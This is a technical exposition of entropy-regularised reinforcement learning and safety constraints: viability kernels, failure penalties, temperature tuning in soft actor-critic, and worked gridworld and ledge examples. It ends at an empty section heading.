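*Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues, 2022) studies agents whose only goal is to maximise future entropy. In one simulation, the agent loses energy at every step and dies when it runs out. It roams through all four rooms of a grid world, but heads for food with little randomness when its energy is low. It avoids death because a dead agent has only one action available forever and so gains no more entropy.

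They also show that this preference depends on using plain entropy. If the designer instead rewards closeness to a uniform choice among the available actions, the bonus becomes

$$\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot \mid x)) - \ln n(x)$$

and its highest possible value is zero in every state, however many actions the state offers. With this bonus, the agent in the doorway prefers the ledge at every temperature. A designer who forbids critical actions and then normalises the entropy by the number of remaining actions would remove the repulsion entirely. Subtracting the logarithm of the total number of actions, including the critical ones, does no harm, because that number is the same in every state.

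### What a higher temperature does

Massiani and colleagues prove what happens to the constrained problem at very high temperatures. Let $q_\alpha$ be its soft action value at temperature $\alpha$, and $q_{\text{ent}}$ the soft action value at temperature 1 when all rewards are zero. Then

$$\max_{(x,a) \text{ viable}} \left| \frac{q_\alpha(x,a)}{\alpha} - q_{\text{ent}}(x,a) \right| \to 0 \quad \text{as } \alpha \to \infty$$

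Dividing the soft Bellman equation by $\alpha$ gives the equation for $q_{\text{ent}}$ with an additional reward of $r/\alpha$, which vanishes as $\alpha$ grows. Because of discounting, $q_\alpha/\alpha$ and $q_{\text{ent}}$ differ by at most $|r|_{\max}/(\alpha(1-\gamma))$, where $|r|_{\max}$ is the largest reward in absolute value. On the ledge, the difference equals this bound, $10/\alpha$. The softmax policy depends only on $q_\alpha/\alpha$, so as $\alpha$ grows it approaches the safe policy with the highest cumulative entropy.

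A corollary adds that the cumulative entropy of the optimal policy never falls as the temperature rises. The proof takes two temperatures $\alpha < \beta$ and any starting state in the kernel. Let $G_\alpha$ and $S_\alpha$ be the expected return and cumulative entropy of the policy that is optimal at $\alpha$, and likewise for $\beta$. Each policy is at least as good as the other at its own temperature:

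$$G_\alpha + \alpha S_\alpha \ge G_\beta + \alpha S_\beta$$
$$G_\beta + \beta S_\beta \ge G_\alpha + \beta S_\alpha$$

Adding the two lines cancels the returns and leaves

$$(\beta - \alpha)(S_\beta - S_\alpha) \ge 0$$

Since $\beta > \alpha$, it follows that $S_\beta \ge S_\alpha$. The first inequality then gives $G_\alpha \ge G_\beta$, so the return never increases as the temperature rises.

Massiani and colleagues call one policy more "S-robust" than another if its cumulative entropy is at least as high from every state in the kernel. Raising the temperature never makes the optimal policy less S-robust, but this corollary applies to the stochastic policy, and designers usually deploy the mode policy, which takes the most likely action in each state. The mode policy has no entropy except where actions tie, so any gain in its robustness must come from the states it visits.

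The fenced cliff, a grid world small enough to solve numerically, illustrates the effect. Three cells in the middle of the bottom row are the cliff, and the right column is the target. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and receives a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches the target. Moves into the cliff are unavailable, so the agent has three actions in cells next to the cliff and four in all others. A move against the outer wall leaves the agent where it is but still counts as an action, so the entropy bonus does not push the agent away from the outer wall.

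When the agent maximises only entropy, it moves towards the top corners. From the left side, the mode policy goes to the top left corner, even though all four actions also remain available forever in the target column. This is because the entropy lost in passing the cliff outweighs the entropy gained later in that column, a result that depends on the discount factor. At moderate temperatures, the agent heads for the target because each step gives a reward of −1, and it takes a longer detour around the cliff as the temperature rises. If the temperature is too high, the agent may never reach the target.

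### From counting actions to following the policy

Researchers measured robustness by viable actions before they connected the idea with entropy. *Beyond Basins of Attraction* compares two models of a running leg, one with a linear spring and one with a nonlinear one. At the top of each hop, the controller chooses the angle at which the leg will land. Both legs have the same viability kernel, but the nonlinear leg has a 36 per cent larger set of viable state-action pairs. It can tolerate errors of up to 20 degrees in the landing angle, compared with 10.75 degrees for the linear leg.

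The viability kernel alone does not show how much room for error a system has. In the extreme case, every state is viable but has exactly one viable action, so only one policy is safe, and it is very sensitive to noise.

Heim and colleagues showed that an agent can learn their safety measure, the count $n(x)$, by trial and error, without a model of the dynamics. In two small simulations, about 8 per cent of the trials ended in failure. They also suggest taking only actions that lead to states where the measure is above a chosen level, and say that the agent can then stay above this level indefinitely. This is true for a level of zero, since every state in the kernel has a viable action that stays in the kernel, but not in general, because a state can have three viable actions that all lead to states with only one.

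The logarithm of this measure, $\ln n(x)$, is the upper bound on the entropy. Rewarding the agent directly with this bound, though seemingly simpler, can give the same score to policies that differ in robustness, as a four-state example from Massiani and colleagues shows. From state S1, one policy goes to S2 and another to S3. A disturbance can bring either of them to S4, but the route through S2 offers more chances to avoid or delay this, so it should count as more robust. However, S3 has an additional viable action, which leads to S4 and raises $n(x)$ at S3, so the two routes get the same score.

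A platform with a centre and a rim illustrates the problem. In the centre, all four actions are viable, but only one keeps the agent there, and the other three lead to the rim. On the rim, only one action is viable, and it leads back to the centre. If the reward is $\ln n(x)$, a policy that always stays in the centre collects $\ln 4$ per step, as much as in the open room. Yet a random action, which is harmless in the room, would probably take the agent from the centre to the rim.

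The entropy bonus does distinguish the centre from the room. To collect ln 4 in the centre, the policy has to take all four actions equally often, and three of them lead to the rim, where it collects no entropy. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the highest cumulative entropy from the centre is 8.66, compared with 13.86 in the room. The measure has to follow the policy's actions to account for where they lead.

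Massiani and colleagues mention another remedy, which is to score each state by the discounted sum of $\ln n(x)$ that an agent collects when it picks viable actions at random, then reward the agent for visiting high-scoring states. However, computing those scores would itself require solving a reinforcement learning problem.

### Cumulative entropy and survival under noise

In one case there is an exact link between entropy and survival. Suppose the dynamics are deterministic and there are no rewards and no discounting. From some state, let $M$ of the possible action sequences of length $N$ be safe. The highest total entropy over $N$ steps is $\ln M$, which the agent reaches by making these sequences equally likely. An agent that picks every action uniformly from all $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions follows a safe sequence with probability $M/|\mathcal{A}|^N$. Therefore

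$$\text{highest total entropy} = N \ln |\mathcal{A}| + \ln \mathbb{P}[\text{a fully random agent stays safe for } N \text{ steps}]$$

The states that offer the most entropy are exactly those from which a fully random agent is most likely to survive.

Arriojas, Adamczyk and colleagues (2021), in *Entropy Regularized Reinforcement Learning Using Large Deviation Theory*, extend this link to rewards. They shift the rewards so that the highest is zero, and imagine a random agent that dies at each step with probability $1 - e^{r/\alpha}$. With deterministic dynamics and no discounting, the optimal entropy-regularised agent behaves like this random agent, given that it has survived. A shifted reward of $r = -1$, for example, gives a 63 per cent risk of death per step at $\alpha = 1$ and 10 per cent at $\alpha = 10$.

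But these results apply to an agent whose every action is random. A deployed mode policy is disturbed by noise in some steps and can correct the effects in others, which can reverse the ranking of two places. Suppose that, on a terrace, three of the four actions are viable and lead back to the terrace, and the fourth is critical. The terrace has a cumulative entropy of $\ln 3/(1-\gamma) = 10.99$, compared with 8.66 for the platform, so an agent without rewards prefers the terrace.

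Suppose a random action replaces the chosen one in 10 per cent of steps. On the terrace, the agent fails with probability 0.025 at each step and survives 100 steps with probability 0.08. From the centre of the platform, a single random action can at worst move the agent to the rim, and its next chosen action brings it back. It fails only if the very next action is also random and is critical, so it survives 100 steps with probability 0.59. In the long run, the terrace is safer only if random actions replace more than 4/7 of the chosen ones.

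Suppose also that the platform gives a reward of 0.3 per step and the terrace gives none. An agent choosing between them prefers the platform at temperatures below about 1.3 and the terrace at higher temperatures. Raising the temperature past this point increases the agent's cumulative entropy, as the corollary requires, but lowers its chance of surviving 100 noisy steps from 59 to 8 per cent. So a higher temperature does not always improve survival under a given action noise. Proving that it does would require further assumptions about the dynamics or the noise.

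Policies with similar entropy can also behave quite differently. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) compares two simulated agents that must find food to survive, at settings where they have similar policy entropy and live for about the same time. The agent that maximises future entropy travels between the two food sources 13.3 times per thousand steps. The other, which follows a theory called active inference, does so 3.8 times and mostly stays close to food.

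Massiani and colleagues present cumulative entropy as a proxy and leave a precise account of its link with action noise to future work. Their evidence that higher temperatures improve robustness is experimental. Their hypothesis starts from constraint tightening, a standard technique in robust control. The designer shrinks the permitted region by a margin large enough to absorb the worst expected disturbance. For the pendulum with gusts of up to 0.5, this could mean holding it within 17 degrees of upright instead of 24.

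According to the hypothesis, entropy regularisation produces *soft* constraint tightening, which restricts the agent to policies that move away from the constraints with at least a given probability. The tightening cannot be strict, because a softmax policy gives every viable action a nonzero probability. In the strip example, the agent in cell 2 steps to the edge 21 per cent of the time.

If the hypothesis is right, it should be possible to find what they call "softly invariant sets". These are parts of the viability kernel where some robustly safe policy can keep the agent and where the entropy-regularised agent stays with high probability. They also suggest the reverse approach, which is to identify a kind of noise that the mode policies can withstand.

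### Continuous actions

The pendulum's torque can take any value between −2 and 2, so there are infinitely many viable actions to count. The usual replacement for Shannon entropy is differential entropy, which uses a probability density $\pi(a \mid x)$:

$$h(\pi(\cdot \mid x)) = -\int \pi(a \mid x) \ln \pi(a \mid x) \, da$$

The bound then becomes the logarithm of the volume of the viable actions. For a single torque, this volume is the total length of the viable range. The bound is ln 4 = 1.39 if all torques are viable, 0 if the viable range has length 1, and −2.30 if it has length 0.1.

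Unlike Shannon entropy, differential entropy has no lower limit. With four discrete actions, the entropy bonus per step is at most 1.39 lower in a state with one viable action than in a state where all four are viable. With continuous actions, the difference grows without limit as the viable range shrinks to a point. A pendulum at rest at the furthest angle from upright that the motor can hold has exactly one viable torque, which is full torque towards upright. Any policy with a density would almost surely choose a weaker torque and let the pendulum fall, so the constrained agent cannot hold it there at any temperature above zero. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) maximises task value plus entropy over densities confined to the safe actions, so it assumes that these actions have positive volume.

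Discretising the torque puts a lower limit on entropy again, but the grid determines how far entropy can fall below that of an unconstrained state. With 5 torque levels, the agent loses at most ln 5 = 1.61 nats per step in a state with one viable level. With 401 levels, it loses up to 5.99. A finer grid can therefore make the agent avoid very constrained states more strongly at the same temperature.

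The volume also depends on how the designer defines the action. Suppose the agent chooses a command $u$ between −1 and 1, and the motor delivers a torque of $2u^3$. Torques between 1 and 2 make up a quarter of the torque range but only about a tenth of the command range. This agent therefore gets less entropy in states that require strong torques than an agent that chooses the torque directly, and has more incentive to avoid those states.

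Finally, the volume of viable actions doesn't depend on whether they lie next to each other. Suppose one state has two separate viable ranges of torque, each of length 1, and another has a single range of length 1.5. The entropy bound is higher in the state with two ranges, 0.69 against 0.41. But motor noise usually shifts the torque by a limited amount, and the agent can tolerate an error of 0.75 in the middle of the single range, compared with only 0.5 in the middle of either separate range. Unlike an entropy bonus, *Beyond Basins of Attraction* accounts for this by keeping an action in its robust set only if every action within the noise bound is also viable and leads to a robust state.

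## Setting penalty and temperature together

The previous section forbade critical actions outright. If a failure penalty takes the place of that constraint, the agent maximises, over all policies,

$$\mathbb{E}[G(x,\pi)] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}[S(x,\pi)] - p\,\mathbb{E}[\rho(x,\pi)]$$

With the entropy term, no finite penalty reproduces the hard constraint exactly, because a softmax policy gives every critical action some probability.

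With Shannon entropy regularisation, the optimal policy gives every action some positive probability, however large the finite penalty for failure. Li, Yang and Zhang (2019), in *A Regularized Approach to Sparse Optimal Policy in Reinforcement Learning*, trace this to the slope of Shannon entropy at zero. Raising an action's probability from zero to a small number $x$ adds roughly $\alpha x \ln(1/x)$ to the entropy bonus and lowers expected value by $x$ times the action's shortfall in value. The gain per unit of probability, $\alpha \ln(1/x)$, grows without limit as $x$ shrinks, so it exceeds any finite shortfall when $x$ is small enough.

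The designer can still make these probabilities as small as desired. How large a penalty this takes depends on the temperature.

### The ledge without its fence

Suppose the ledge from the previous section no longer has a hard constraint. Two of the four actions keep the agent on the ledge and give a reward of 1. The other two, now available, make the agent fall, which gives a reward of 0 and a penalty of $p$. The episode continues after a fall, and the agent stays in the failed state forever. It receives no reward there, but it still has four actions and receives an entropy bonus for choosing among them. The discount factor is 0.9.

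The failed state has a soft value of $\alpha \ln 4/(1-\gamma) = 13.86\,\alpha$, so a falling action has the value

$$q_{\text{fall}} = -p + 0.9 \times 13.86\,\alpha = -p + 12.48\,\alpha$$

Suppose the designer wants each falling action to have a probability of 1 per cent, which leaves 49 per cent for each staying action. For any action of a softmax policy, the soft value of the state is $V = q - \alpha \ln \pi$. On the ledge this gives $V = q_{\text{stay}} + 0.713\,\alpha$, and therefore

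$$q_{\text{stay}} = 1 + 0.9\,(q_{\text{stay}} + 0.713\,\alpha) \quad\Rightarrow\quad q_{\text{stay}} = 10 + 6.42\,\alpha$$

A falling action is 49 times less likely than a staying one, so its value must be lower by $\alpha \ln 49 = 3.89\,\alpha$, which makes it $10 + 2.53\,\alpha$. Setting the two expressions for $q_{\text{fall}}$ equal gives

$$p = 9.95\,\alpha - 10$$

The same calculation for smaller probabilities gives the other rows of this table.

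| Probability of each falling action | $\alpha = 1$ | $\alpha = 2$ | $\alpha = 5$ | $\alpha = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 10 | 40 | 89 |
| 0.1% | 2.4 | 15 | 52 | 114 |
| 0.01% | 4.8 | 20 | 64 | 138 |

At $\alpha = 1$, the reward for staying on the ledge, worth 10 in total, is already enough to hold the probability of each falling action to 1 per cent. Higher temperatures require a larger penalty. If the designer keeps $p = 40$ and raises the temperature from 5 to 10, the probability of each falling action rises from 1 to 12 per cent.

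If two actions lead to a fall and each has a probability of 1 per cent per step, the agent falls in 98 per cent of 200-step episodes. Reducing that to 1 per cent of episodes requires a probability of 0.0025 per cent for each falling action. At $\alpha = 5$, this takes a penalty of about 71 instead of 40. The increase is fairly small because the probability falls exponentially with $p/\alpha$. Each further tenfold reduction in the probability requires raising the penalty by about $2.3\,\alpha$ to $2.5\,\alpha$.

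The ratio $p/\alpha$ matters in other tasks too. Dividing the objective by $\alpha$ doesn't change the best policy, so a task with reward $r$, temperature $\alpha$ and penalty $p$ has the same solution as one with reward $r/\alpha$, temperature 1 and penalty $p/\alpha$. Once the temperature is high enough to make the rewards negligible, only $p/\alpha$ determines how likely the critical actions are. In Massiani and colleagues' gridworld, a high enough temperature overcame any fixed penalty.

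The penalty also determines whether the entropy bonus keeps the agent off the ledge in the first place. Suppose the agent again stands in the doorway and chooses between the ledge and the open room. Setting the two soft values equal gives the condition for indifference:

$$e^{1/\alpha} + e^{-p/\alpha} = 2$$

With a very large penalty, the agent switches to the room at $\alpha = 1.44$, as it did with the hard constraint. With $p = 10$ it switches at almost exactly the same $\alpha$, but with $p = 2$ it switches only at $\alpha = 2.08$. With $p \le 1$ the equation has no solution, and the agent prefers the ledge at every temperature. When the penalty for falling is small, the falling actions add almost as much to the agent's freedom of choice as viable ones, so the ledge no longer seems to lack options.

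### The approximation theorem

In their 2025 paper, Massiani and colleagues prove that a large enough penalty brings the optimal policy as close to the constrained one as the designer likes. Let $\pi_\alpha$ be the optimal policy under the hard constraint at temperature $\alpha > 0$, and $\pi_{\alpha,p}$ the optimal policy with penalty $p$. For any $\delta > 0$ and $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a finite $p^*$ such that, for every $p > p^*$, the policy $\pi_{\alpha,p}$ is δ-safe and

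$$\max_{(x,a)\text{ viable}} \left| \pi_{\alpha,p}(a \mid x) - \pi_\alpha(a \mid x) \right| < \varepsilon$$

The theorem assumes deterministic dynamics and finitely many states and actions. The failure signal $c$ can be any dynamic indicator, so it may come before the failure itself.

Like the proof without entropy, this one bounds the value of viable actions from below and that of critical actions from above.

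After a viable action, a deterministic safe policy never incurs the penalty and collects no entropy, so its soft value is its ordinary return. The optimal soft value can't be lower, so every viable action has a value of at least some constant $v_1$ that depends on neither $p$ nor $\alpha$. This step requires non-negative entropy, which is guaranteed with finitely many actions, but differential entropy can be negative.

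After a critical action, the agent can collect at most a return $u_1$ and an entropy bonus $\alpha u_2$, and it can't avoid a discounted risk of at least $u_3 > 0$. So every critical action has a value of at most

$$u_1 + \alpha u_2 - p\,u_3$$

With $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions, the constants can be

$$u_1 = \frac{r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{\gamma \ln |\mathcal{A}|}{1-\gamma}, \qquad u_3 = \min_{(x,a)\text{ critical}} \left[ c(x,a) + \gamma \min_\pi \mathbb{E}[\rho(f(x,a),\pi)] \right]$$

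These differ slightly from the published ones. The paper multiplies the entropy term by an unnecessary factor of $|\mathcal{A}|$ and leaves out the $\gamma$ in $u_3$, which makes $u_3$ too large when the failure signal comes late. Neither slip affects the theorem, which only states that a finite threshold exists.

The two bounds give the probability of a critical action. The denominator of the softmax is at least as large as the term for one viable action, so

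$$\pi_{\alpha,p}(a \mid x) \le \exp\!\left( \frac{u_1 + \alpha u_2 - p\,u_3 - v_1}{\alpha} \right)$$

The right-hand side is below $\delta$ when

$$p > \frac{u_1 - v_1}{u_3} + \alpha\,\frac{u_2 - \ln \delta}{u_3}$$

This threshold is linear in the temperature $\alpha$. The constant term accounts for the rewards, and the term proportional to $\alpha$ accounts for the entropy available after a critical action and the required level of safety.

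For the ledge alone, we can use the actual returns, $u_1 = 0$ and $v_1 = 10$. With $u_2 = 12.48$, $u_3 = 1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the formula gives $17.08\,\alpha - 10$, which is 24 at $\alpha = 2$ and 75 at $\alpha = 5$. The exact values were 10 and 40. The bound is higher mainly because it ignores the entropy the agent collects by staying on the ledge.

A δ-safe policy could still choose quite differently from the constrained policy among the viable actions, so the proof needs a second threshold. As $p$ grows, the soft value of each viable action never rises and never drops below $v_1$, so it converges. In the limit, the critical actions drop out of the sum in the soft Bellman equation because their exponentials tend to zero, which leaves the soft Bellman equation of the constrained problem. That equation has only one solution, so the values and the policy converge to those of the constrained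 problem.

This argument shows that the second threshold exists but not how large it is. A short calculation fills the gap. Let $\kappa$ be the largest total probability that $\pi_{\alpha,p}$ gives to critical actions in any state of the kernel. Compared with the constrained equation, the penalised one adds a term $-\alpha \ln(1-\kappa_{x'})$ to the soft value of the next state, where $\kappa_{x'} \le \kappa$ is the critical probability there. This term acts like a small reward at every step. Adding up these rewards and passing the result through the softmax gives

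$$\left| \pi_{\alpha,p}(a \mid x) - \pi_\alpha(a \mid x) \right| \le \frac{\kappa}{1-\gamma}$$

So a policy that is safe enough is close to the constrained one. With $\gamma = 0.99$, matching every probability to within 0.01 requires $\kappa \le 0.0001$. The second threshold is also linear in $\alpha$, because $\delta$ enters the penalty only through its logarithm.

### A different entropy can remove critical actions completely

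Critical actions keep some probability because the designer has chosen Shannon entropy. Li and colleagues show that the optimal policy can give bad actions a probability of exactly zero if the slope of the bonus at zero is finite. One such bonus is a form of Tsallis entropy,

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(1 - \sum_a \pi(a \mid x)^2\Big)$$

*Perspectives on Tsallis Statistics for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) illustrates the difference with seven options that have different scores. Softmax gives all seven a nonzero probability, while the rule derived from this Tsallis entropy does so for only two.

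On the ledge, let $\lambda$ be the weight of this bonus. Repeating the earlier calculation shows that the falling actions have zero probability when $p \ge 1.625\,\lambda - 10$. With $\lambda = 10$, a penalty of 6.25 makes the sampled policy strictly safe, and the penalised and constrained policies are then identical on the ledge. The required penalty still rises with $\lambda$, and Li and colleagues prove that the policy becomes uniform as $\lambda$ grows.

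However, this entropy increases much less than Shannon entropy when there are many options. A state with a thousand equally likely actions scores only a third more than a state with four, while its Shannon entropy is five times as high. An agent that already has several viable actions would therefore gain little from seeking more. Massiani and colleagues use only Shannon entropy in their experiments and leave the search for other suitable bonuses to future work.

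### When the mode policy is safe

The mode policy can be strictly safe even when the sampled policy is not. In any state, the most probable of $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions has a probability of at least $1/|\mathcal{A}|$. If each critical action has a probability below that, none can be the most probable, so the mode policy never takes one. With four actions, any $\delta$ below 25 per cent is enough.

On the ledge, this happens even without a penalty. At $\alpha = 5$ and $p = 0$, the sampled policy takes a falling action in 40 per cent of steps. However, each staying action is still more probable than each falling one, so the mode policy never leaves the ledge.

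The mode isn't always so easy to keep safe. Suppose there are no rewards and every state has four actions. At a fork, two actions lead to a narrow ledge, where one action holds the agent in place and the other three make it crash immediately. The other two lead onto a slide, where the agent crashes on its eleventh action whatever it does. A crash incurs a penalty of $p$, and the agent keeps collecting entropy afterwards. The discount factor is again 0.9.

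The narrow ledge is viable and the slide is not. But an agent that is careful on the ledge has to repeat the same action for ever, so with a large penalty the ledge's soft value is close to zero. On the slide the agent can choose freely all the way down and after the crash. The value on arrival there is

$$13.86\,\alpha - 0.9^{10}\,p = 13.86\,\alpha - 0.349\,p$$

The mode policy therefore chooses the slide whenever the penalty $p$ is below $39.8\,\alpha$. With $p = 100$, it is safe at temperatures $\alpha$ up to about 2.5 and is certain to crash at higher ones.

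Comparing the two bounds from the proof directly gives a sufficient condition for a safe mode:

$$p > \frac{u_1 - v_1 + \alpha u_2}{u_3}$$

At the fork, $u_1 = v_1 = 0$, $u_2 = 12.48$ and $u_3 = 0.9^{11} = 0.314$, which gives $39.8\,\alpha$. So the linear growth with temperature is not just a weakness of the proof. If the failure signal came earlier, with the first action on the slide, any positive penalty would keep the mode policy off the slide.

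Massiani and colleagues also claim that penalties above a finite threshold recover the constrained mode exactly. This is true if every state has a single most probable action under the constraint. With finitely many states, the gap in probability between that action and the runner-up then has a positive minimum. Applying the theorem with $\varepsilon$ below half that minimum guarantees that the same action is most probable under the penalty.

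The claim can fail when there are ties. At $\alpha = 1/\ln 2$, the constrained agent in the doorway is indifferent between the room and the ledge, so its mode policy picks each half the time. With a finite penalty, the left side of the indifference condition is $2 + e^{-p/\alpha}$, which is always above 2, so the ledge is slightly more valuable. The penalised mode policy therefore always chooses the ledge, which has critical actions, however large the penalty. This policy is still safe when there is no noise.

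A slightly weaker result holds in general. Once the penalty exceeds a finite threshold, every most probable action of the penalised policy is also a most probable action of the constrained one. The threshold can be high if two actions are nearly tied. In the doorway, the penalty needed to make the room the most probable choice is 7.2 at $\alpha = 1.45$ and 11.7 at $\alpha = 1.443$.

### Ending the episode at failure

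The discussion so far has assumed that the agent keeps collecting entropy after a failure. Massiani and colleagues use this setting in their proofs and their gridworld, and point out that it is the harder one. In their pendulum and hopper experiments, failure ends the episode, so the agent stops receiving the entropy bonus. They note that losing the bonus acts as an additional penalty that grows automatically with the temperature.

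On the ledge, the additional penalty equals the $12.48\,\alpha$ entropy bonus that a fallen agent would otherwise collect. Ending the episode removes this bonus, and each falling action then has a probability below 0.1 per cent at every temperature, even with $p = 0$. Ending the episode helps less at the fork, where the agent still collects an entropy bonus on the way down, so the penalty needed for a safe mode drops only from $39.8\,\alpha$ to $27.3\,\alpha$.

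The entropy bonus lost in a fall can be as large as the explicit penalty. In the pendulum task, the bonus is at most $1.39\,\alpha$ per step, which with the paper's discount factor of 0.99 is worth up to $139\,\alpha$ over an endless episode. At $\alpha = 1$, the lost bonus could therefore exceed the penalty of 90. A fall also ends the negative task rewards, which add up to about −49 for a pendulum held upright, and this reduces the net loss from falling.

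The same mechanism discourages the agent from reaching a goal that ends the episode. Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022) demonstrate this in *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?* with a chain of five positions. The agent gets −0.05 per step until it reaches the last position, where the episode ends. At $\alpha = 0.2$, a random policy receives an entropy bonus of about 0.14 per step, so each extra step brings a net gain of 0.09. SAC with this fixed temperature made hardly any progress towards the goal. When Yu and colleagues let the episode continue after the goal and tuned the temperature automatically, SAC learned the task as well as versions without this incentive to prolong the episode.

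A two-legged robot shows the effect on a task with a real failure. The robot gets up to 300 for walking to the end of a course and −100 for a fall, which ends the episode. In one of Yu and colleagues' SAC runs, it learned to do the splits and stay there, which avoided a fall and let it keep collecting the entropy bonus. The behaviour began after about a million training steps and was still present at two million, when the bonus had become very small. This would look to a designer like the idleness caused by too large a penalty, but lowering $p$ alone might not fix it.

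With continuous actions, the extra penalty can change sign, because differential entropy can be negative and each further step then adds a negative term to the agent's return. If the pendulum's policy had an average entropy of −1, ending the episode would avoid a loss of $100\,\alpha$, which at $\alpha = 0.9$ would cancel the whole penalty of 90. Yu and colleagues warn that negative entropy can make an agent end episodes earlier than it should.

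The units of the action also matter. Expressing the torque in units ten times smaller adds $\ln 10 = 2.30$ to the entropy in every state. This constant makes no difference to the optimal policy if episodes never end, but if they end at failure, it has the same effect as an alive bonus of $2.30\,\alpha$ per step.

Yu and colleagues tried two remedies. One subtracts the running average from the entropy bonus, so that an extra step brings no gain or loss on average. This keeps the differences in entropy between states, which push the agent away from the constraint. The other removes the entropy from the critic's values and keeps it only in the actor's update. They generally prefer this version, but it no longer rewards the agent for reaching states with many viable actions. The critic's values would still reflect the falls that a random policy risks near the edge, so the agent could remain somewhat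 cautious.

### Two settings that move at once

Many implementations of SAC adjust the temperature during training. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* introduced a rule that adjusts it until the average entropy matches a target. The temperature typically starts at 1 and falls as the policy becomes less random. For a single torque, a target of −1 is the entropy of a uniform distribution over an interval of length 0.37.

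Lowering the temperature during training, a common practice, makes both the penalty and the temperature harder to set. Higher temperatures need larger penalties, so a penalty that suits the final temperature may be too small earlier in training. By the end, the temperature may be so low that it barely pushes the policy away from the constraint. Massiani and colleagues therefore used fixed temperatures, and they advise against lowering the temperature during training if robustness matters.

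Adjusting the penalty automatically as well can make the problem worse. Yu and colleagues trained SAC with a Lagrange multiplier on six navigation tasks that allowed one violation per 2,000 steps. Standard SAC still exceeded the limit after five million steps on the two tasks that involved pushing an object, while both modified versions met it on all six. Yu and colleagues attribute the failures to the changing entropy bonus, which further shifts the values the critic has to learn when the multiplier already keeps changing them.

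### A tuning order

These results suggest settling the choices in the following order.

1. **Episode endings.** End the episode at failure but not at success. After a success, let the agent stay in the goal state and go on collecting entropy. With continuous actions, check that the average entropy is positive in the chosen units.

2. **Temperature.** Fix the scale of the rewards, then choose a fixed $\alpha$. A useful guide is that $\alpha \ln 2$ is the reward per step that the agent will give up to double its number of equally good viable actions. If the designer would accept a loss of 0.1 per step for that, $\alpha$ should start at about 0.14.

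3. **Penalty.** Start from the value $p_0$ of the previous sweep without entropy, where $H$ is the longest delay before the failure signal, and add an allowance for the temperature:

$$p = p_0 + \alpha\,\frac{u_2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{\gamma^{H+1}}$$

If the episode ends at failure, $u_2$ only has to account for the entropy collected before then, which is at most $\ln|\mathcal{A}|\,(\gamma + \dots + \gamma^{H+1})$. With rewards between 0 and 1, four actions, $\gamma = 0.99$, $H = 10$, $\delta = 0.0001$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the formula gives a penalty of about 25 if failure ends the episode and 94 if it doesn't.

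4. **Measured threshold.** The formula is a worst case, so find the smallest penalty that works at two different temperatures and draw a straight line through the results. The line gives a starting value for other temperatures, though the true threshold need not be exactly straight. Measure how often the sampled policy takes actions that lead to failure, as well as whether the mode policy fails.

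5. **Joint adjustment.** Raise the temperature in steps, and raise the penalty along the line each time. If the mode policy fails without any added noise, the penalty is too small for that temperature. If it fails only under noise, a higher temperature may help. Stop when the loss of return is no longer acceptable. If the rewards are later multiplied by some factor, multiply $\alpha$ and $p$ by the same factor, which leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

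## Training the policy and testing it under action noise

The theorems so far describe exact optimal policies. On larger tasks, soft actor-critic only approximates these, so it takes a test to show how well the result withstands noise. Massiani and colleagues ran such tests in their 2025 paper, on the pendulum and on a simulated hopping robot. The procedure uses standard SAC throughout:

1. Set a failure penalty and end each episode at failure.
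2. Train at ten fixed temperatures, from 0.1 to 1.0, without adding noise to the actions. Train 25 times at each temperature with different random seeds, which determine the initial networks and the random choices during training.
3. From each run, keep the saved network that reached the highest sum of return and weighted entropy.
4. Replace the trained random policy with its mode policy.
5. At every step, add a random number to the action, drawn uniformly from an interval around zero. Noise of 0.5 means an interval from −0.5 to 0.5. Run 100 episodes at each of eleven noise sizes, starting from zero, and count the episodes without a failure.

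Step 4 needs some care when actions are continuous. SAC's actor usually samples from a normal distribution and squashes the sample into the permitted range. At deployment, most implementations use the squashed mean, which isn't always the most probable action. If the normal distribution has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the squashed mean is zero torque, but the squashed distribution peaks at 96 per cent of full torque in either direction. The squashed mean is close to the most probable action only when the distribution is narrow, and high temperatures make it wide.

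### The cliff with and without a fence

Before training any networks, Massiani and colleagues solved the cliff gridworld numerically, with a discount factor of 0.95. In the fenced version, described earlier, the agent takes a longer detour around the cliff at higher temperatures. In the open version, the agent can step into the cliff, where it incurs the penalty once and stays forever.

Apart from the penalty, the cliff is exactly like the target. Both end the reward of −1 per step and leave the agent four actions to choose from. The cliff is also closer to the start, so without a penalty the agent does better by jumping. If there is no entropy bonus, any penalty above 19 prevents this, because an agent that walks forever loses only 20 in total. With the bonus, the penalty has to grow with the temperature, as on the unfenced ledge.

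For a range of temperatures, Massiani and colleagues computed the smallest penalty that makes the mode policy safe. They also computed the highest probability that the random policy gives to any critical action. The policies became safer as the penalty rose and less safe as the temperature rose.

### SARSA and Q-learning on the same grid

The cliff comes from Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, which uses a larger version to compare two older algorithms. The agent receives a penalty of 1 per step and 100 for falling, after which it returns to the start. It usually takes the action with the highest estimated value, but in 10 per cent of steps it picks one of the four actions at random.

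Q-learning values the next state by its best action, while SARSA values it by the action the agent takes next, which is sometimes random. As a result, Q-learning learns the shortest path, along the edge, and SARSA learns a longer path through the upper part of the grid. The edge path passes ten cells next to the cliff, and in each the agent has a 2.5 per cent chance of stepping off at random. It falls on about 22 per cent of attempts, which lowers its return far more than a few extra steps would. SARSA's values include this loss, but Q-learning's are calculated as if the agent will always act perfectly from the next step on.

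Like SARSA's values, SAC's soft values take the agent's own future randomness into account. But SARSA learns about the policy that is collecting the data, while SAC is off-policy, meaning it can reuse data from earlier policies. Massiani and colleagues point out that entropy regularisation brings SARSA's caution to off-policy learning, and that an earlier algorithm called G-learning does the same on the cliff. The reasons for the caution are partly different. SARSA avoids the edge because random steps lead to falls, so it would have little reason to stay away if there were a fence. The entropy-regularised agent would still avoid the edge, because it also has fewer actions there.

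SARSA takes the safer path only while the agent keeps exploring. Sutton and Barto note that if the agent gradually stops exploring, both algorithms end up on the edge path. The same problem arises when a designer lowers SAC's temperature during training.

### The pendulum

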